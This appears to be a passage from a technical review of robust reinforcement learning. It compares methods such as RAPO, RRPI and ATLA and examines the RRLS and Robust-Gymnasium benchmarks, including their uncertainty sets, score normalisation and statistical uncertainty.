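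Some standard algorithms already contain a penalty of this kind. SAC rewards a policy for its entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. The entropy bonus satisfies

$$\alpha H(\pi)=\min_{\nu}\sum_a\pi(a)\big[-\alpha\log\nu(a)\big],$$

where the minimum is over all probability distributions $\nu$. An adversary can be imagined predicting the policy's action with $\nu$ and paying a small bonus for actions it considers likely. A policy that always takes the same action receives nothing, and one that chooses equally between two actions receives at least $0.69\alpha$. Maximising return plus entropy is therefore the same as maximising the worst-case return over this set of reward bonuses.

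*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) formally connects entropy-regularised learning to robustness for some problems, but the designer cannot use the result to specify a range of friction or mass. Entropy may help explain why SAC, trained only in the nominal environment, had a better worst case than M2TD3 on Hopper 2, but SAC also differs from M2TD3's base algorithm in other ways.

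### Adding simulators or learned models

A KL set around a deterministic simulator contains only that simulator, because every other next state has a nominal probability of zero. Kim and Sreenath's method, robust adversarial policy optimisation (RAPO), therefore trains with an ensemble of simulators that have different physical parameters.

RAPO gives more weight to simulators in which the policy does badly. If simulator $k$ has a score $h_k$, based on the critic's predictions, and an initial weight $w_k$, its new weight is proportional to $w_k e^{-\beta h_k}$. For example, if low, normal and high friction have scores of 200, 900 and 1000, with equal initial weights and $\beta=0.002$, low friction receives 69% of the weight, normal friction 17% and high friction 14%. RAPO keeps all the environments, including the better ones that EPOpt would discard.

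A separate network predicts the best $\eta$ in the KL dual for each state and action, much as RFQI's second network predicts the cap. The dual is flat at its maximum, so a small error of $\delta$ in $\eta$ changes the result only by an amount proportional to $\delta^2$.

Kim and Sreenath first tested RAPO on Walker, scaling its mass, inertia, friction or motor torque from 0.5 to 1.5 times the nominal value. Training covered only 0.8 to 1.2. Over five seeds, RAPO performed about as well as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RL algorithm, within the training range. It did better than PPO, DR, RARL and EPOpt outside that range.

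In a harder test, a simulated quadrotor had to move a load hanging from a cable along a set path. Training used loads of up to 0.25 kg and cables of up to 0.5 m. The shifted test used 0.5 kg and 1 m, and doubled the range of the random forces. The table gives the load's typical distance from the path.

| Method | Error in the training range | Error in the shifted test | Crashes in the shifted test |
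|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| PPO with DR | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RARL | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

The errors leave out episodes that ended in a crash, so RAPO's advantage is probably larger than the difference in errors. Kim and Sreenath base the crash rates on 20 episodes, but 12% and 16% of 20 are not whole numbers, so the precision of these rates is unclear. RAPO samples altered simulators, so its results do not show what a method can achieve with nominal data alone.

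Robust regularised policy iteration (RRPI) learns from a fixed dataset. In *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026) train several neural networks to predict the next state, and these networks form the uncertainty set. For each state and action, the critic learns from whichever network predicts the worst outcome. This has little effect where data are plentiful and the networks' predictions are similar, but it makes the critic's value estimates pessimistic where data are sparse and the predictions differ.

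Each round of RRPI also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. The penalty is zero if the policy stays the same, so RRPI changes policy only if the new policy's worst-case return, minus the penalty, is at least as high as the old policy's. With exact calculations, the worst-case return therefore never falls from one round to the next.

Lin and colleagues tested RRPI on 18 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection for offline RL, covering HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker. Scores are scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and an expert gets 100. Over four seeds, RRPI averaged 89.1, compared with 88.2 for PMDB, the next best method. It beat PMDB on 11 datasets but lost on five of the six from HalfCheetah. Replacing the worst prediction with one from a randomly chosen network lowered the score on every dataset, by between 1.2% and 71.9%, so the adversary seems to help.

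These scores measure performance in the environment that produced the data. RRPI's uncertainty set represents what the data leave unknown about that environment, not how another environment might differ. If all the networks make similar predictions after training on a million transitions from a dry floor, the set contains almost only models of the dry floor, and optimising against it does not prepare the policy for a wet one.

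### Adding robustness after training

*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) leaves the trained policy unchanged and adds planning at run time. The agent first learns a policy, a value function and a model of the dynamics in the nominal environment. At each step, it uses the model to predict the results of several action sequences. It shifts every predicted state a short distance in the direction that lowers its value, then chooses the actions that perform best despite these shifts.

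The limit on the shift is a distance between states, as in a Wasserstein set. A small change in a robot's mass causes a small change in the next state, so this limit can represent a slightly heavier robot in a deterministic simulator, which a total-variation or KL set cannot. The designer can also choose the size of the shift after training.

Herremans and colleagues tested the method on Hopper and on Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm, with five seeds and 20 episodes per seed. They changed Hopper's torso mass and friction, and Reacher's damping and gear ratio, separately and together. The method's performance fell less than the original policy's in every case. Planning without the harmful shifts often gave no benefit, although it helped on Reacher. On Hopper, larger shifts improved robustness up to a point, then performance declined.

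The predictions are reliable only near the agent's past experience, so the program cuts a sequence short when several learned models disagree. Without this rule, the method did worse on Reacher than the original policy. Another weakness is that the adversary lowers the nominal value instead of the robust one. For a single predicted step, this is one robust Bellman update of the nominal values, but longer predictions have no such interpretation. Longer predictions still worked better on Hopper, perhaps because a state from which the robot will certainly fall is bad in both the nominal and the worst environment.

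*AdaRL* (Li, Leng and colleagues, 2025) limits the complexity of the policy instead of using an adversary. It restricts the rank of the policy's weight matrices, which is the number of independent patterns that a matrix can combine. A 256 × 256 matrix contains 65,536 weights, but any such matrix of rank 10 can be written as the product of two thin matrices with 5,120 weights in total. AdaRL adjusts the rank during training because too low a rank prevents the policy from learning the task, while too high a rank makes it sensitive to chance features of the training data.

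Li and colleagues report that AdaRL outperforms SAC and two robust methods on MuJoCo tasks. However, AdaRL draws its training dynamics at random from a Wasserstein set, so it needs more than nominal data. It also optimises an average, which makes it closer to DR than to RFQI.

### Do nominal-only methods perform worse?

Zouitine and colleagues, in the paper that introduced the RRLS benchmark, divide practical robust methods into those that sample only the nominal environment and those that can sample the whole uncertainty set. They say the first group has a firmer mathematical basis but performs worse because it cannot learn from transitions in other environments. The benchmark includes only methods that sample the whole set, so its results do not test this claim.

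A method trained only on data from the nominal environment can perform worse than one that can sample the shifted environments. Suppose two floors behave identically when dry, but water makes one slippery and the other sticky. A nominal-only method receives the same data from both floors and trains the same policy, however large the dry-floor dataset is. A method that can sample the wet floors can train a suitable policy for each.

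The experimental evidence is less clear. Panaganti and colleagues compared RFQI with soft-robust learning, which trains in several altered environments. The two performed similarly on the cart-and-pole task, and RFQI did better on Hopper when the leg joint was made stiffer. But the soft-robust version for Hopper used DDPG, an older algorithm that also hurt the performance of RARL and M3DDPG in the M2TD3 experiments. A fair test would use the same base algorithm for both kinds of method and test them in the same environments.

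The mathematical advantage is also smaller in practice than claimed. RFQI's guarantee requires good coverage of the nominal environment and a rectangular uncertainty set. A total-variation set around a deterministic simulator excludes even a small change in mass. M2TD3 has no comparable guarantee, but its training set includes the heavier robots that the designer wants the policy to control.

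## RRLS: six MuJoCo tasks with fixed uncertainty sets

A fair comparison of robust methods needs common tasks, uncertainty sets and scoring. RRLS (Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite) is an open-source package that aims to provide these, using the six MuJoCo tasks described in the first section. Zouitine and colleagues released it in 2024 with a comparison of five methods, all built on TD3.

### Why robust RL needed a common test

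Before RRLS, researchers usually chose their own ranges and tests. Pinto et al., Rajeswaran et al. and Tanabe et al. all tested Hopper, but with different parameters or ranges, so a method's score in one of these papers is a poor guide to how it would rank in another. The choice of range can matter more than the choice of method, as it did with Hopper's two friction ranges in the M2TD3 experiments.

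Zouitine and colleagues argue that results are hard to reproduce and compare without standard benchmarks. They cite a review by Moos, Hansel and colleagues (2022), *Robust Reinforcement Learning: A Review of Foundations and Recent Advances*, on the need for such benchmarks.

Before RRLS, Google's Real-World RL suite (2020) added practical difficulties to simulated tasks such as balancing a pole and walking. SourcePulse's *realworldrl_suite* page lists safety constraints, delayed actions and observations, noise, and disturbances that change over time. RRLS covers fewer kinds of difficulty, but it supplies uncertainty sets and test environments for measuring worst-case return. The usual practice of averaging over environments can hide failures. Ruderman, Everett and colleagues investigated such failures in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* by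 looking for the settings in which trained agents do badly.

### The uncertainty sets

The main uncertainty sets in RRLS come from the M2TD3 experiments. Every task has a set with one uncertain parameter and a set with two, and all except InvertedPendulum also have a set with three.

The published list differs from the original in one place. Zouitine and colleagues give a friction range of 0.1–3 for HalfCheetah 1, whereas Tanabe and colleagues used 0.1–4 and called the narrower version Small HalfCheetah 1. This may be a misprint, but the difference matters because M2TD3's worst-case return was much higher on the narrower range.

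A second group of uncertainty sets follows RARL and consists of forces applied to the robot's body. Each force component can take any value from −3 to 3.

| Task | Where the forces act | Force components |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | Torso and both front legs | 6 |
| HalfCheetah | Torso and both feet | 6 |
| Hopper | Foot | 2 |
| HumanoidStandup | Torso, right thigh and left foot | 6 |
| InvertedPendulum | Pole | 1 |
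| Walker | One leg and the left foot | 4 |

For InvertedPendulum, the paper names one component but gives the set two dimensions. The Walker set differs from the original RARL experiment, in which the adversary pushed both feet.

### How the package changes an environment

SuReLI, the Toulouse research group that maintains RRLS, developed it as part of a project on controllers for airships that carry heavy loads. The package adds two commands to Gymnasium, a standard programming interface for RL environments, one to read the physical parameters and one to set them. A user can set the parameters at the start of an episode or change them partway through, for example to simulate a robot picking up a parcel.

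Three wrappers, which are layers of code between the learning program and the simulator, use these commands to support different training methods:

- The domain randomisation (DR) wrapper draws new parameters for every episode, uniformly unless the user supplies another rule.
- The adversarial wrapper lets a second policy choose the parameters at each step, as in methods based on RARL.
- The action wrapper mixes the policy's action with an adversary's, as in NR-MDP.

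The formula for the action wrapper is $\alpha a+(1-\alpha)\bar a$, where $a$ is the policy's action and $\bar a$ is the adversary's. Here $\alpha$ is the policy's share of control, but in the NR-MDP formula given earlier it was the adversary's, so copying $\alpha=0.1$ from that formula would give the adversary 90% of the control instead of 10%.

RRLS follows the M2TD3 experiments in testing each policy on a grid of ten values per parameter and scoring it by its lowest and mean return over the grid. Three parameters give 1,000 environments. With five episodes of up to 1,000 steps in each, testing one policy can take 5 million steps, as many as Zouitine and colleagues used to train it.

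### The 2024 comparison

Zouitine and colleagues compared TD3, DR, M2TD3, RARL and NR-MDP on the five three-parameter sets. They trained each method for 5 million steps with ten seeds and tested it under static uncertainty with five episodes per environment. TD3 trained only in the nominal environment.

Using a shared base algorithm improves on the M2TD3 experiments, in which RARL used the older DDPG. The implementations still differed. M2TD3 ran on Tanabe and colleagues' code and learned from batches of 100 transitions, while TD3 came from another library and used batches of 256.

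To combine tasks with very different returns, Zouitine and colleagues normalised each return $v$ as

$$\text{score}=\frac{v-v_{\text{TD3}}}{\lvert v_{\text{M2TD3}}-v_{\text{TD3}}\rvert}.$$

TD3 therefore scores 0, and M2TD3 scores 1 whenever it does better than TD3. The table gives means and standard deviations. The first six score columns are for the worst case.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | HumanoidStandup | Walker | Mean, worst case | Mean, average case |
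|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 1.00 ± 0.27 | 1.00 ± 0.16 | 1.00 ± 0.65 | 1.00 ± 3.32 | 1.00 ± 0.63 | 1.00 ± 1.01 | 1.00 ± 0.59 |
| DR | 0.06 ± 0.16 | 1.07 ± 0.36 | 0.86 ± 0.82 | 0.04 ± 4.10 | 0.57 ± 0.37 | 0.52 ± 1.16 | 1.68 ± 0.72 |
| RARL | 0.44 ± 0.30 | 0.13 ± 0.08 | 0.50 ± 0.22 | 0.44 ± 2.94 | 0.12 ± 0.09 | 0.33 ± 0.73 | −0.30 ± 0.71 |
| TD3 | 0.00 ± 0.34 | 0.00 ± 0.06 | 0.00 ± 0.21 | 0.00 ± 2.27 | 0.00 ± 0.10 | 0.00 ± 0.60 | 0.00 ± 0.68 |
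| NR-MDP | −0.25 ± 0.10 | −0.10 ± 0.24 | −0.31 ± 0.40 | −2.22 ± 1.51 | −0.04 ± 0.01 | −0.58 ± 0.45 | −0.58 ± 0.15 |

M2TD3 had the best worst-case mean on every task except HalfCheetah, where DR was slightly ahead. DR had the best average-case score on all five tasks, as expected of a method that optimises the average.

The paper's text and table disagree about whether DR or RARL has the better worst-case performance. According to the text, DR is better except on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker. In the table, DR is better on those three tasks, and RARL is better on Ant and HumanoidStandup. The unnormalised returns agree with the table. On HalfCheetah, for example, DR's worst-case return was 2,211 and RARL's was −212.

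RARL looks better here than in the M2TD3 experiments, where its worst-case return was usually below TD3's. In RRLS, RARL used TD3 as its base algorithm, and its worst-case return was higher than plain TD3's on all five tasks. However, its average return was sometimes much lower. On HalfCheetah, RARL's worst-case return was 334 points above TD3's, but its average return was 2,144 points below.

NR-MDP probably scores low because its training never includes a much heavier leg or a slippery floor. In a separate test, Zouitine and colleagues ran NR-MDP and RARL, each against the adversary it had trained with. NR-MDP's return on HalfCheetah was 10,990 against its own adversary but −819 in the worst fixed environment. A high return against a training adversary is therefore poor evidence of robustness to other changes. The researchers warn against using this test to rank the two methods, because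 the two adversaries differ in what they can do.

TD3 and NR-MDP are also at a disadvantage on Hopper because its nominal torso mass lies outside the test range, so neither method trains in any of the test environments.

The average-case scores depend on the ranges too, because every grid point counts equally. In nine-tenths of the test environments, Ant's front left leg has at least seven times its nominal mass. DR's high average on Ant therefore mostly reflects its performance with a very heavy leg. An engineer who expected masses to stay near their nominal values would need to weight the grid points differently.

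### How certain the differences are

Ten training runs per method leave a lot of uncertainty about the mean return when results vary widely between seeds. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the mean extends 0.72 standard deviations to each side with ten seeds, 1.24 with five, and 2.48 with three.

The next table compares the worst-case returns of M2TD3 and DR before normalisation. The last column is the standard error of the difference, $\sqrt{(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)/10}$, where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the two standard deviations. A difference of less than about two standard errors could easily be due to chance.

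| Task | M2TD3 | DR | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,323 ± 649 | 20 ± 395 | 2,303 | 240 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,032 ± 410 | 2,211 ± 916 | −180 | 317 |
| Hopper | 274 ± 132 | 245 ± 167 | 29 | 67 |
| HumanoidStandup | 71,901 ± 24,317 | 64,887 ± 30,049 | 7,014 | 12,224 |
| Walker | 2,214 ± 1,330 | 1,318 ± 778 | 896 | 487 |

M2TD3 is clearly better than DR only on Ant. Its advantage on Walker is suggestive, and the other three differences are smaller than their standard errors. M2TD3's advantage over plain TD3 is much clearer, exceeding four standard errors on every task except HumanoidStandup.

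More seeds would settle some of these comparisons, but running them would take much more compute. If the true difference on Walker equals the measured one, an experiment would need about 24 seeds per method for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The same calculation gives about 240 seeds on HumanoidStandup and over 400 on Hopper. The 29-point difference on Hopper may be too small to be worth detecting.

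Zouitine and colleagues acknowledge that the large spread prevents statistical conclusions in many environments. In their summary column, M2TD3's spread of 1.01 is the mean of its five standard deviations, not the standard deviation of its mean score. If results on different tasks are independent, the standard error of the mean score is about 0.22 for M2TD3 and 0.27 for DR, so the difference of 0.48 between their mean scores is about 1.4 standard errors. The NR-MDP results are also inconsistent. The normalised spread of 0.40 on Hopper corresponds to about 82 points of return, but the unnormalised table gives 9.

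### The same sets in two experiments

In the M2TD3 paper, Tanabe and colleagues also tested M2TD3 and DR on these five sets after 5 million steps, which provides a further check. The table compares the worst-case returns.

| Task | M2TD3, 2022 paper | M2TD3, RRLS | DR, 2022 paper | DR, RRLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 100 | 2,323 | −320 | 20 |
| HalfCheetah | 930 | 2,032 | 1,090 | 2,211 |
| Hopper | 284 | 274 | 210 | 245 |
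| HumanoidStandup | 62,000 | 71,901 | 54,100 | 64,887 |
| Walker | 1,940 | 2,214 | 1,320 | 1,318 |

On each of the five tasks, the method that did better in one experiment also did better in the other. If each comparison were a coin toss, this would happen only once in 32 times. The agreement makes M2TD3's advantage on tasks such as Walker more believable than the RRLS results alone do.

The returns themselves differ between papers. Besides the large gap on Ant noted earlier, M2TD3's score on HalfCheetah more than doubled, even though the RRLS experiment used the original M2TD3 code. The experiments may have used different versions of the simulator or the tasks. Researchers testing a new method on the RRLS sets should therefore rerun the older methods instead of copying their published scores.

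### A unit that differs between tasks

The normalised score measures every result in units of M2TD3's gain over TD3, so when that gain is small, modest differences in return become large differences in score.

On HumanoidStandup, M2TD3's worst-case return was only 11% (7,324 points) higher than TD3's. NR-MDP's was 25% (16,259 points) lower than TD3's, giving it a score of −2.22. On Walker, NR-MDP's return was 86% lower than TD3's, but its score is only −0.04 because M2TD3's gain was so large. HumanoidStandup therefore accounts for most of NR-MDP's overall score of −0.58. Its mean score over the other four tasks is about −0.18.

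The unit is also uncertain. M2TD3's gain over TD3 on HumanoidStandup is 7,324, with a standard error of about 9,300, so the data do not establish that M2TD3 is better there. Another ten seeds could easily give M2TD3 a mean return 5,000 points lower, which would shrink the unit to 2,324. Even if NR-MDP's returns stayed the same, its score on this task would then fall from −2.22 to −7.00, and its overall score from −0.58 to about −1.5. The published standard deviations do not include this uncertainty.

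The same effect appears in Zouitine and colleagues' paper on time-constrained robust MDPs, which uses the same formula. One of their methods scored 7.79 on Hopper under drift but 1.61 on Ant, so Hopper contributes almost five times as much as Ant to the method's mean score.

The absolute value in the formula can also cause confusion. If M2TD3 did worse than TD3, its score would be −1, and a score of 1 would no longer represent M2TD3's performance, though this did not happen in the RRLS experiment. Zouitine and colleagues publish the unnormalised returns in an appendix. These avoid these problems, but a reader has to compare them one task at a time.

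### Why noise lowers the worst-case score

Even with a perfect unit, the lowest of many measured returns tends to be too low. Suppose a policy has the same expected return $\mu$ in all $N$ test environments, and single episodes vary around it with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. With $m$ episodes in each environment, the measured means have a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt m$. Some are too high and others too low by chance, and taking the minimum picks out one that is too low. If the errors are roughly normal, the expected minimum is

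$$\mu-c_N\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt m},$$

where $c_N$ is about 1.54 for 10 environments, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The table shows how far the score falls below the true worst case when $\sigma=500$.

| Episodes per environment | 10 environments | 100 environments | 1,000 environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 344 | 561 | 725 |
| 30 | 141 | 229 | 296 |
| 50 | 109 | 177 | 229 |

With five episodes in each of 1,000 environments, the score would be about 725 points too low. Adding parameters increases the error because the grid then has more environments. Tanabe and colleagues ran 30 episodes per environment, which would reduce the error to about 296 points.

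The error in RRLS also depends on when the researcher takes the minimum. Finding each trained policy's lowest return and then averaging these over the ten seeds leaves the full error of 725. Averaging the returns over seeds in each environment before taking the minimum reduces the error to about 229, because each average then includes 50 episodes. Zouitine and colleagues describe their scores as an average of worst-case performance over ten seeds, which suggests the first method, but they do not state the order. SuReLI's instructions explain how to build the test environments but mention no function that calculates the minimum, so different users may choose different orders.

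The choice would matter even without noise. Suppose one trained policy gets 100 at low friction and 900 at high friction, and another trained with a different seed gets the reverse. Each policy has a worst-case return of 100. If the researcher averages over seeds first, both environments have a mean of 500, so the worst-case score is 500. An engineer will install only one policy, so finding each policy's worst case before averaging gives a score closer to what the engineer needs to know.

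The error can also change which policy looks more robust, because it is largest for policies that perform equally well everywhere. Suppose policy X has an expected return of 1,000 in all 1,000 environments, while policy Y has 2,000 in 999 of them and 400 in the last, so X has the better worst case. With $\sigma=500$ and five episodes per environment, X's expected score is about 275. Y's stays close to 400, because noise rarely pushes its average return in any other environment below that in the bad one, so the test would usually rank Y first.

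A standard deviation of 500 is only an example, since Zouitine and colleagues do not report how much returns vary between episodes in the same environment. MuJoCo's physics is deterministic, so if the trained policy is also deterministic, only the starting position changes between episodes. The true error may be much smaller, particularly for a robot that always falls immediately.

One remedy is to run another 100 episodes in the environment with the lowest measured return and report only the new mean. This adds little to the 5,000 episodes that the policy has already run. The new episodes had no influence on the choice of environment, so chance no longer pulls the result down. X would then score about 1,000 and Y about 400. The result may be slightly too high if the first round picked the wrong environment.

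### Sets with more parameters

A grid becomes impractical as the number of parameters grows. A grid with ten values for each of Ant's six force components contains a million environments, and testing one policy in all of them could take 5 billion steps. RRLS also lets users adjust 13 masses on Ant, and ten values for each would give ten trillion environments.

A coarser grid requires less computation. For example, using only the ends and midpoint of each force component's range gives 729 environments. But the worst environment may lie between these points, as the worst friction for HalfCheetah sometimes did in the M2TD3 experiments.

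Even the ten-point grid may leave out part of the set. According to SuReLI's instructions, the package divides each range into ten segments. If it uses the lower end of each segment, the highest friction it tests for HalfCheetah is 3.61, not 4. This value came up repeatedly as the worst friction in the IWOCS results. With three parameters, 27% of the set would then lie above the highest tested value of at least one parameter. The grid would include only one of the set's eight corners, the one where every parameter has its lowest value.

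When there are too many environments to test, a search like the one in IWOCS can replace the grid. It concentrates on environments where the policy seems to do badly, but it may find one policy's failures more easily than another's. The policy whose failures are harder to find would then get the higher score. Researchers can reduce this risk by repeating the search from several starting points and testing every policy in all the bad environments found for any policy.

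### The missing optimum

An RRLS score does not show how much room for improvement remains. A score of 1 means only that a method matches M2TD3, and nobody knows the best possible worst-case return on these tasks. A low worst-case return, such as M2TD3's 274 on Hopper, may therefore mean either that the policy is poor or that the worst environment is too hard for any policy.

Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*, solve this problem for artificial systems by working backwards. Normally, a designer specifies how a system moves and what each action costs, then looks for the best policy. They instead choose the lowest possible cost from every state in advance and construct a system for which it is correct. The systems have the form

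$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t)+g(s_t)a_t+w_t,$$

where $f$ describes how the system moves by itself, $g$ is the effect of the action and $w_t$ is random noise. The designer fixes everything except $f$ and solves the Bellman equation for it.

In a one-dimensional example, let the cost of each step be $1.5s^2+a^2$, the discount factor 0.5, the variance of the noise 0.1, and the effect of the action $g=1$. Suppose the designer wants the lowest possible total cost from state $s$ to be $2s^2+0.2$. The equation then gives $f(s)=s$ as one solution, and the best action is $a=-s/2$. A learned policy that always corrects the full distance, $a=-s$, has a total cost of $2.5s^2+0.25$. Starting from $s=1$, its total cost is 2.75, which is exactly 0.55 above the lowest possible cost of 2.20.

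Ibrahim and colleagues use the method to generate jointed robot arms and wheeled vehicles with adjustable noise, motor strength and other sources of difficulty. They test the algorithms under the same sequences of random noise, so luck during an episode affects them all alike. RRLS users could do something similar by starting every policy from the same set of positions.

The known optimum applies to a single system, whereas RRLS requires the best worst-case return over a whole set. A policy's worst-case return cannot exceed the best return possible in the hardest environment of the set. In a family of constructed systems, this limit is known exactly, and a policy that reached it would be optimal. But a policy that falls short may still be the best possible, because different environments may require different actions. The constructed systems are also simpler than a walking robot that touches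 the ground, so they complement the MuJoCo tasks rather than replace them.

### Use since 2024

The first known paper to reuse the RRLS results is by the same team. Zouitine and colleagues' paper on time-constrained robust MDPs has the same date as the RRLS paper and includes the same scores for TD3, DR, M2TD3 and RARL, so the match is not an independent replication.

There is little evidence of wider use. On 24 December 2024, Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, recorded 20 stars (users' bookmarks) and no forks (copies for further development) for the RRLS code. Its record shows no later change to the code. These counts are a weak measure of research use, because a researcher can install the package without starring or forking it. However, *Robust Gymnasium* still described robust RL in 2025 as lacking standard benchmarks, with policies tested in "distinct, one-off environments".

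## Robust-Gymnasium: disturbances to observations, actions and dynamics

RRLS tests policies under changes to the agent's body, the floor and outside forces. Robust-Gymnasium, which Gu, Shi and colleagues introduced in *Robust Gymnasium*, also disturbs observations, actions and rewards, and it has more than sixty tasks, compared with six in RRLS. It lets researchers build their own tests, whereas RRLS comes with fixed uncertainty sets.

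The tasks come from eleven families, four of which account for most of them: 11 MuJoCo tasks such as Hopper and Ant, 12 robot-arm tasks, nine tasks with added safety limits, and 12 in which several agents share control of one robot. The other families cover simple two-dimensional games, mazes, a Fetch arm, a kitchen robot, two sets of robot-hand tasks and a humanoid. The *Overview* in Robust Gymnasium's documentation gives a total of at least 170 tasks, which may reflect later additions or a different way of counting.

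### Where and how the disturbances act

A disturbance can enter at three points in each time step:

1. The environment produces a state and a reward. The observation module can change either before the agent receives it.
2. The agent chooses an action based on the state it was shown. The action module can change the action before the robot carries it out.
3. The simulator calculates the next state from the true state and the executed action. The environment module can change the dynamics or the reward function used in this calculation.

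The return counts the rewards before the observation module changes them, so a false reward can mislead the agent but cannot raise its score. Not every task supports every disturbance.

Gu and colleagues distinguish four modes:

- Random disturbance adds noise, by default from a Gaussian or uniform distribution, to a signal or a physical parameter.
- Adversarial disturbance comes from an algorithm that tries to lower the return within a set limit.
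- Internal dynamics shift changes the robot itself, for example by lengthening its torso from 0.3 to 0.5.
- External disturbance changes the surroundings, such as the wind or the distance between an arm and its table. In one task, a second arm obstructs the first while it tries to open a door.

These modes overlap because the first two describe how a disturbance is chosen and the last two describe what it changes. A random change in the wind, for example, fits both the random and external modes. The paper lists wind as an external disturbance but calls an experiment with varying wind and gravity an internal shift. A reader therefore needs to know the exact settings of a test as well as its mode.

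The user also chooses whether a disturbance acts at every step, once per episode, at fixed intervals or at random moments. Uncertainty in a limb's length, for example, is static if the length changes only between episodes and dynamic if it changes at every step.

### Building a Hopper task

To build a test with altered limbs, a researcher selects Hopper, the environment module and an internal dynamics shift. The paper's settings draw the initial torso length from 0.3–0.5 and the foot length from 0.29–0.49. During training, the lengths then follow

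$$\text{torso}=0.4+0.1\sin(0.2\,i),\qquad \text{foot}=0.39+0.1\sin(0.2\,i),$$

where $i$ is a counter. Finally, the researcher decides whether the changes apply in training, in testing or in both, and can add another disturbance, such as sensor noise. The program passes these settings to the environment along with each action.

Both lengths follow the same wave, so the torso and the foot reach their longest and shortest lengths together. After the initial draw, the robot never has a long torso and a short foot, a combination that a grid over the two ranges would include. The wave also makes extreme lengths more common, with about 41% of torso lengths falling in the top or bottom tenth of the range, compared with 20% for a uniform draw.

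The formula labels the counter $i$ as an episode number, but the text calls it the training step number, so it is unclear whether $i$ counts episodes or time steps. The two readings pose different problems. One full wave takes about 31 counts, so the robot's body stays fixed while it hops if $i$ counts episodes, but would grow and shrink about 32 times in a 1,000-step episode if $i$ counts time steps.

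### Disturbance in training or only in testing

Gu and colleagues use two kinds of evaluation. "In-training" evaluation applies the disturbance during both training and testing, which measures how well an algorithm learns under it. "Post-training" evaluation applies it only during testing, which measures how well a finished policy handles a new disturbance. In the RRLS comparison, domain randomisation was closer to the first case and plain TD3 to the second.

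Good performance in training may depend on the disturbance staying the same. A policy that has learned to correct for a sensor that reads five degrees too high will make a five-degree error once an engineer repairs the sensor.

Noisy rewards matter only during training, so they require a third experimental setup. Gu and colleagues trained PPO on HalfCheetah with noisy rewards and tested it without noise, although they labelled this experiment "post-training". They suggest that the noise may improve the return in noise-free tests.

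### Observation attacks and ATLA

An observation attack changes what the policy sees but leaves the robot where it is. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained an adversary to find the most harmful false observations. In state $s$, the adversary chooses a false state $\hat s$ from a permitted set, such as all readings within a distance $\epsilon$ of the truth. If the policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP in which its action is $\hat s$, its reward is the negative of the policy's, and the probability of reaching $s'$ is

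$$\hat P(s,\hat s,s')=\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\,P(s,a,s').$$

Any standard RL algorithm can therefore train the adversary, which requires running the policy but not access to its weights. On Ant and HalfCheetah, an earlier strong attack made the robots stop and left them with less than a tenth of their normal reward, while the learned adversary made them move backwards.

Zhang and colleagues' defence, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), trains the policy and the adversary in turns, as RARL does. The policy's task is harder than in RARL because it no longer observes the true state. If the adversary can shift a robot's reading of its distance from a ledge by up to 5 cm, a reading of 10 cm could mean any distance from 5 to 15 cm. A policy that uses only the current reading has to treat all these distances alike, but earlier readings and actions can narrow the range. Zhang and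 colleagues therefore also trained policies with memory, and found that these could be more robust.

A policy that withstands one attack may fail against a stronger one, so the return against any particular attack is only an upper limit on the worst-case return. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) introduced another attack, PA-AD, and used it in place of ATLA's adversary during training. The original ATLA still did better against the kind of attack it had trained with, but the new version had a larger advantage against PA-AD.

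### The experiments

The table summarises the main experiments in *Robust Gymnasium*. OMPO is an algorithm for environments whose dynamics change. RSC is designed to resist misleading correlations, and DBC learns a compact description of the state that leaves out irrelevant details.

| Task | Algorithm | Disturbance | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | PPO, SAC | Gaussian noise in states or actions; for PPO, standard deviation 0.1 or 0.15 | Return falls; for PPO, most sharply when noise appears only in testing |
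| Ant | OMPO | Gravity 9.81–19.62 m/s² and wind 0.8–1.2 | Return well below that in a stationary environment |
| Hopper | OMPO | Changing torso and foot lengths | Return well below that in a stationary environment |
| Opening a door | RSC, ATLA, DBC | Door distance and handle height vary together | RSC is the most robust |
| Lifting an object | RSC, ATLA, DBC | Object's position and colour vary together | RSC is the most robust |
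| Ant | PPO | False states from a language model | Return falls more than under uniform noise |

The paper gives the noise levels and parameter ranges, but it shows the returns only as curves. The single-agent experiments used three seeds, too few to establish small differences.

The noise levels are also hard to compare. An error of 0.1 radians in a joint angle is about 5.7 degrees, while an error of 0.1 in a fast joint's velocity may be negligible. Adding the same amount of noise to states and actions therefore does not test both equally severely.

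OMPO's returns may be lower because walking under twice normal gravity is harder for any policy, rather than because OMPO adapts badly. The experiment does not settle which, as it includes neither another algorithm nor an estimate of the best possible return.

The robot-arm tasks favour RSC because they contain the kind of correlation it was designed to resist. Two of RSC's designers, Laixi Shi and Yuejie Chi, also worked on the benchmark. ATLA trains against small errors in observations, here limited to 0.01, which are a different kind of disturbance from moving a door. RobustRLlib later compared ATLA with other methods on a common set of tests.

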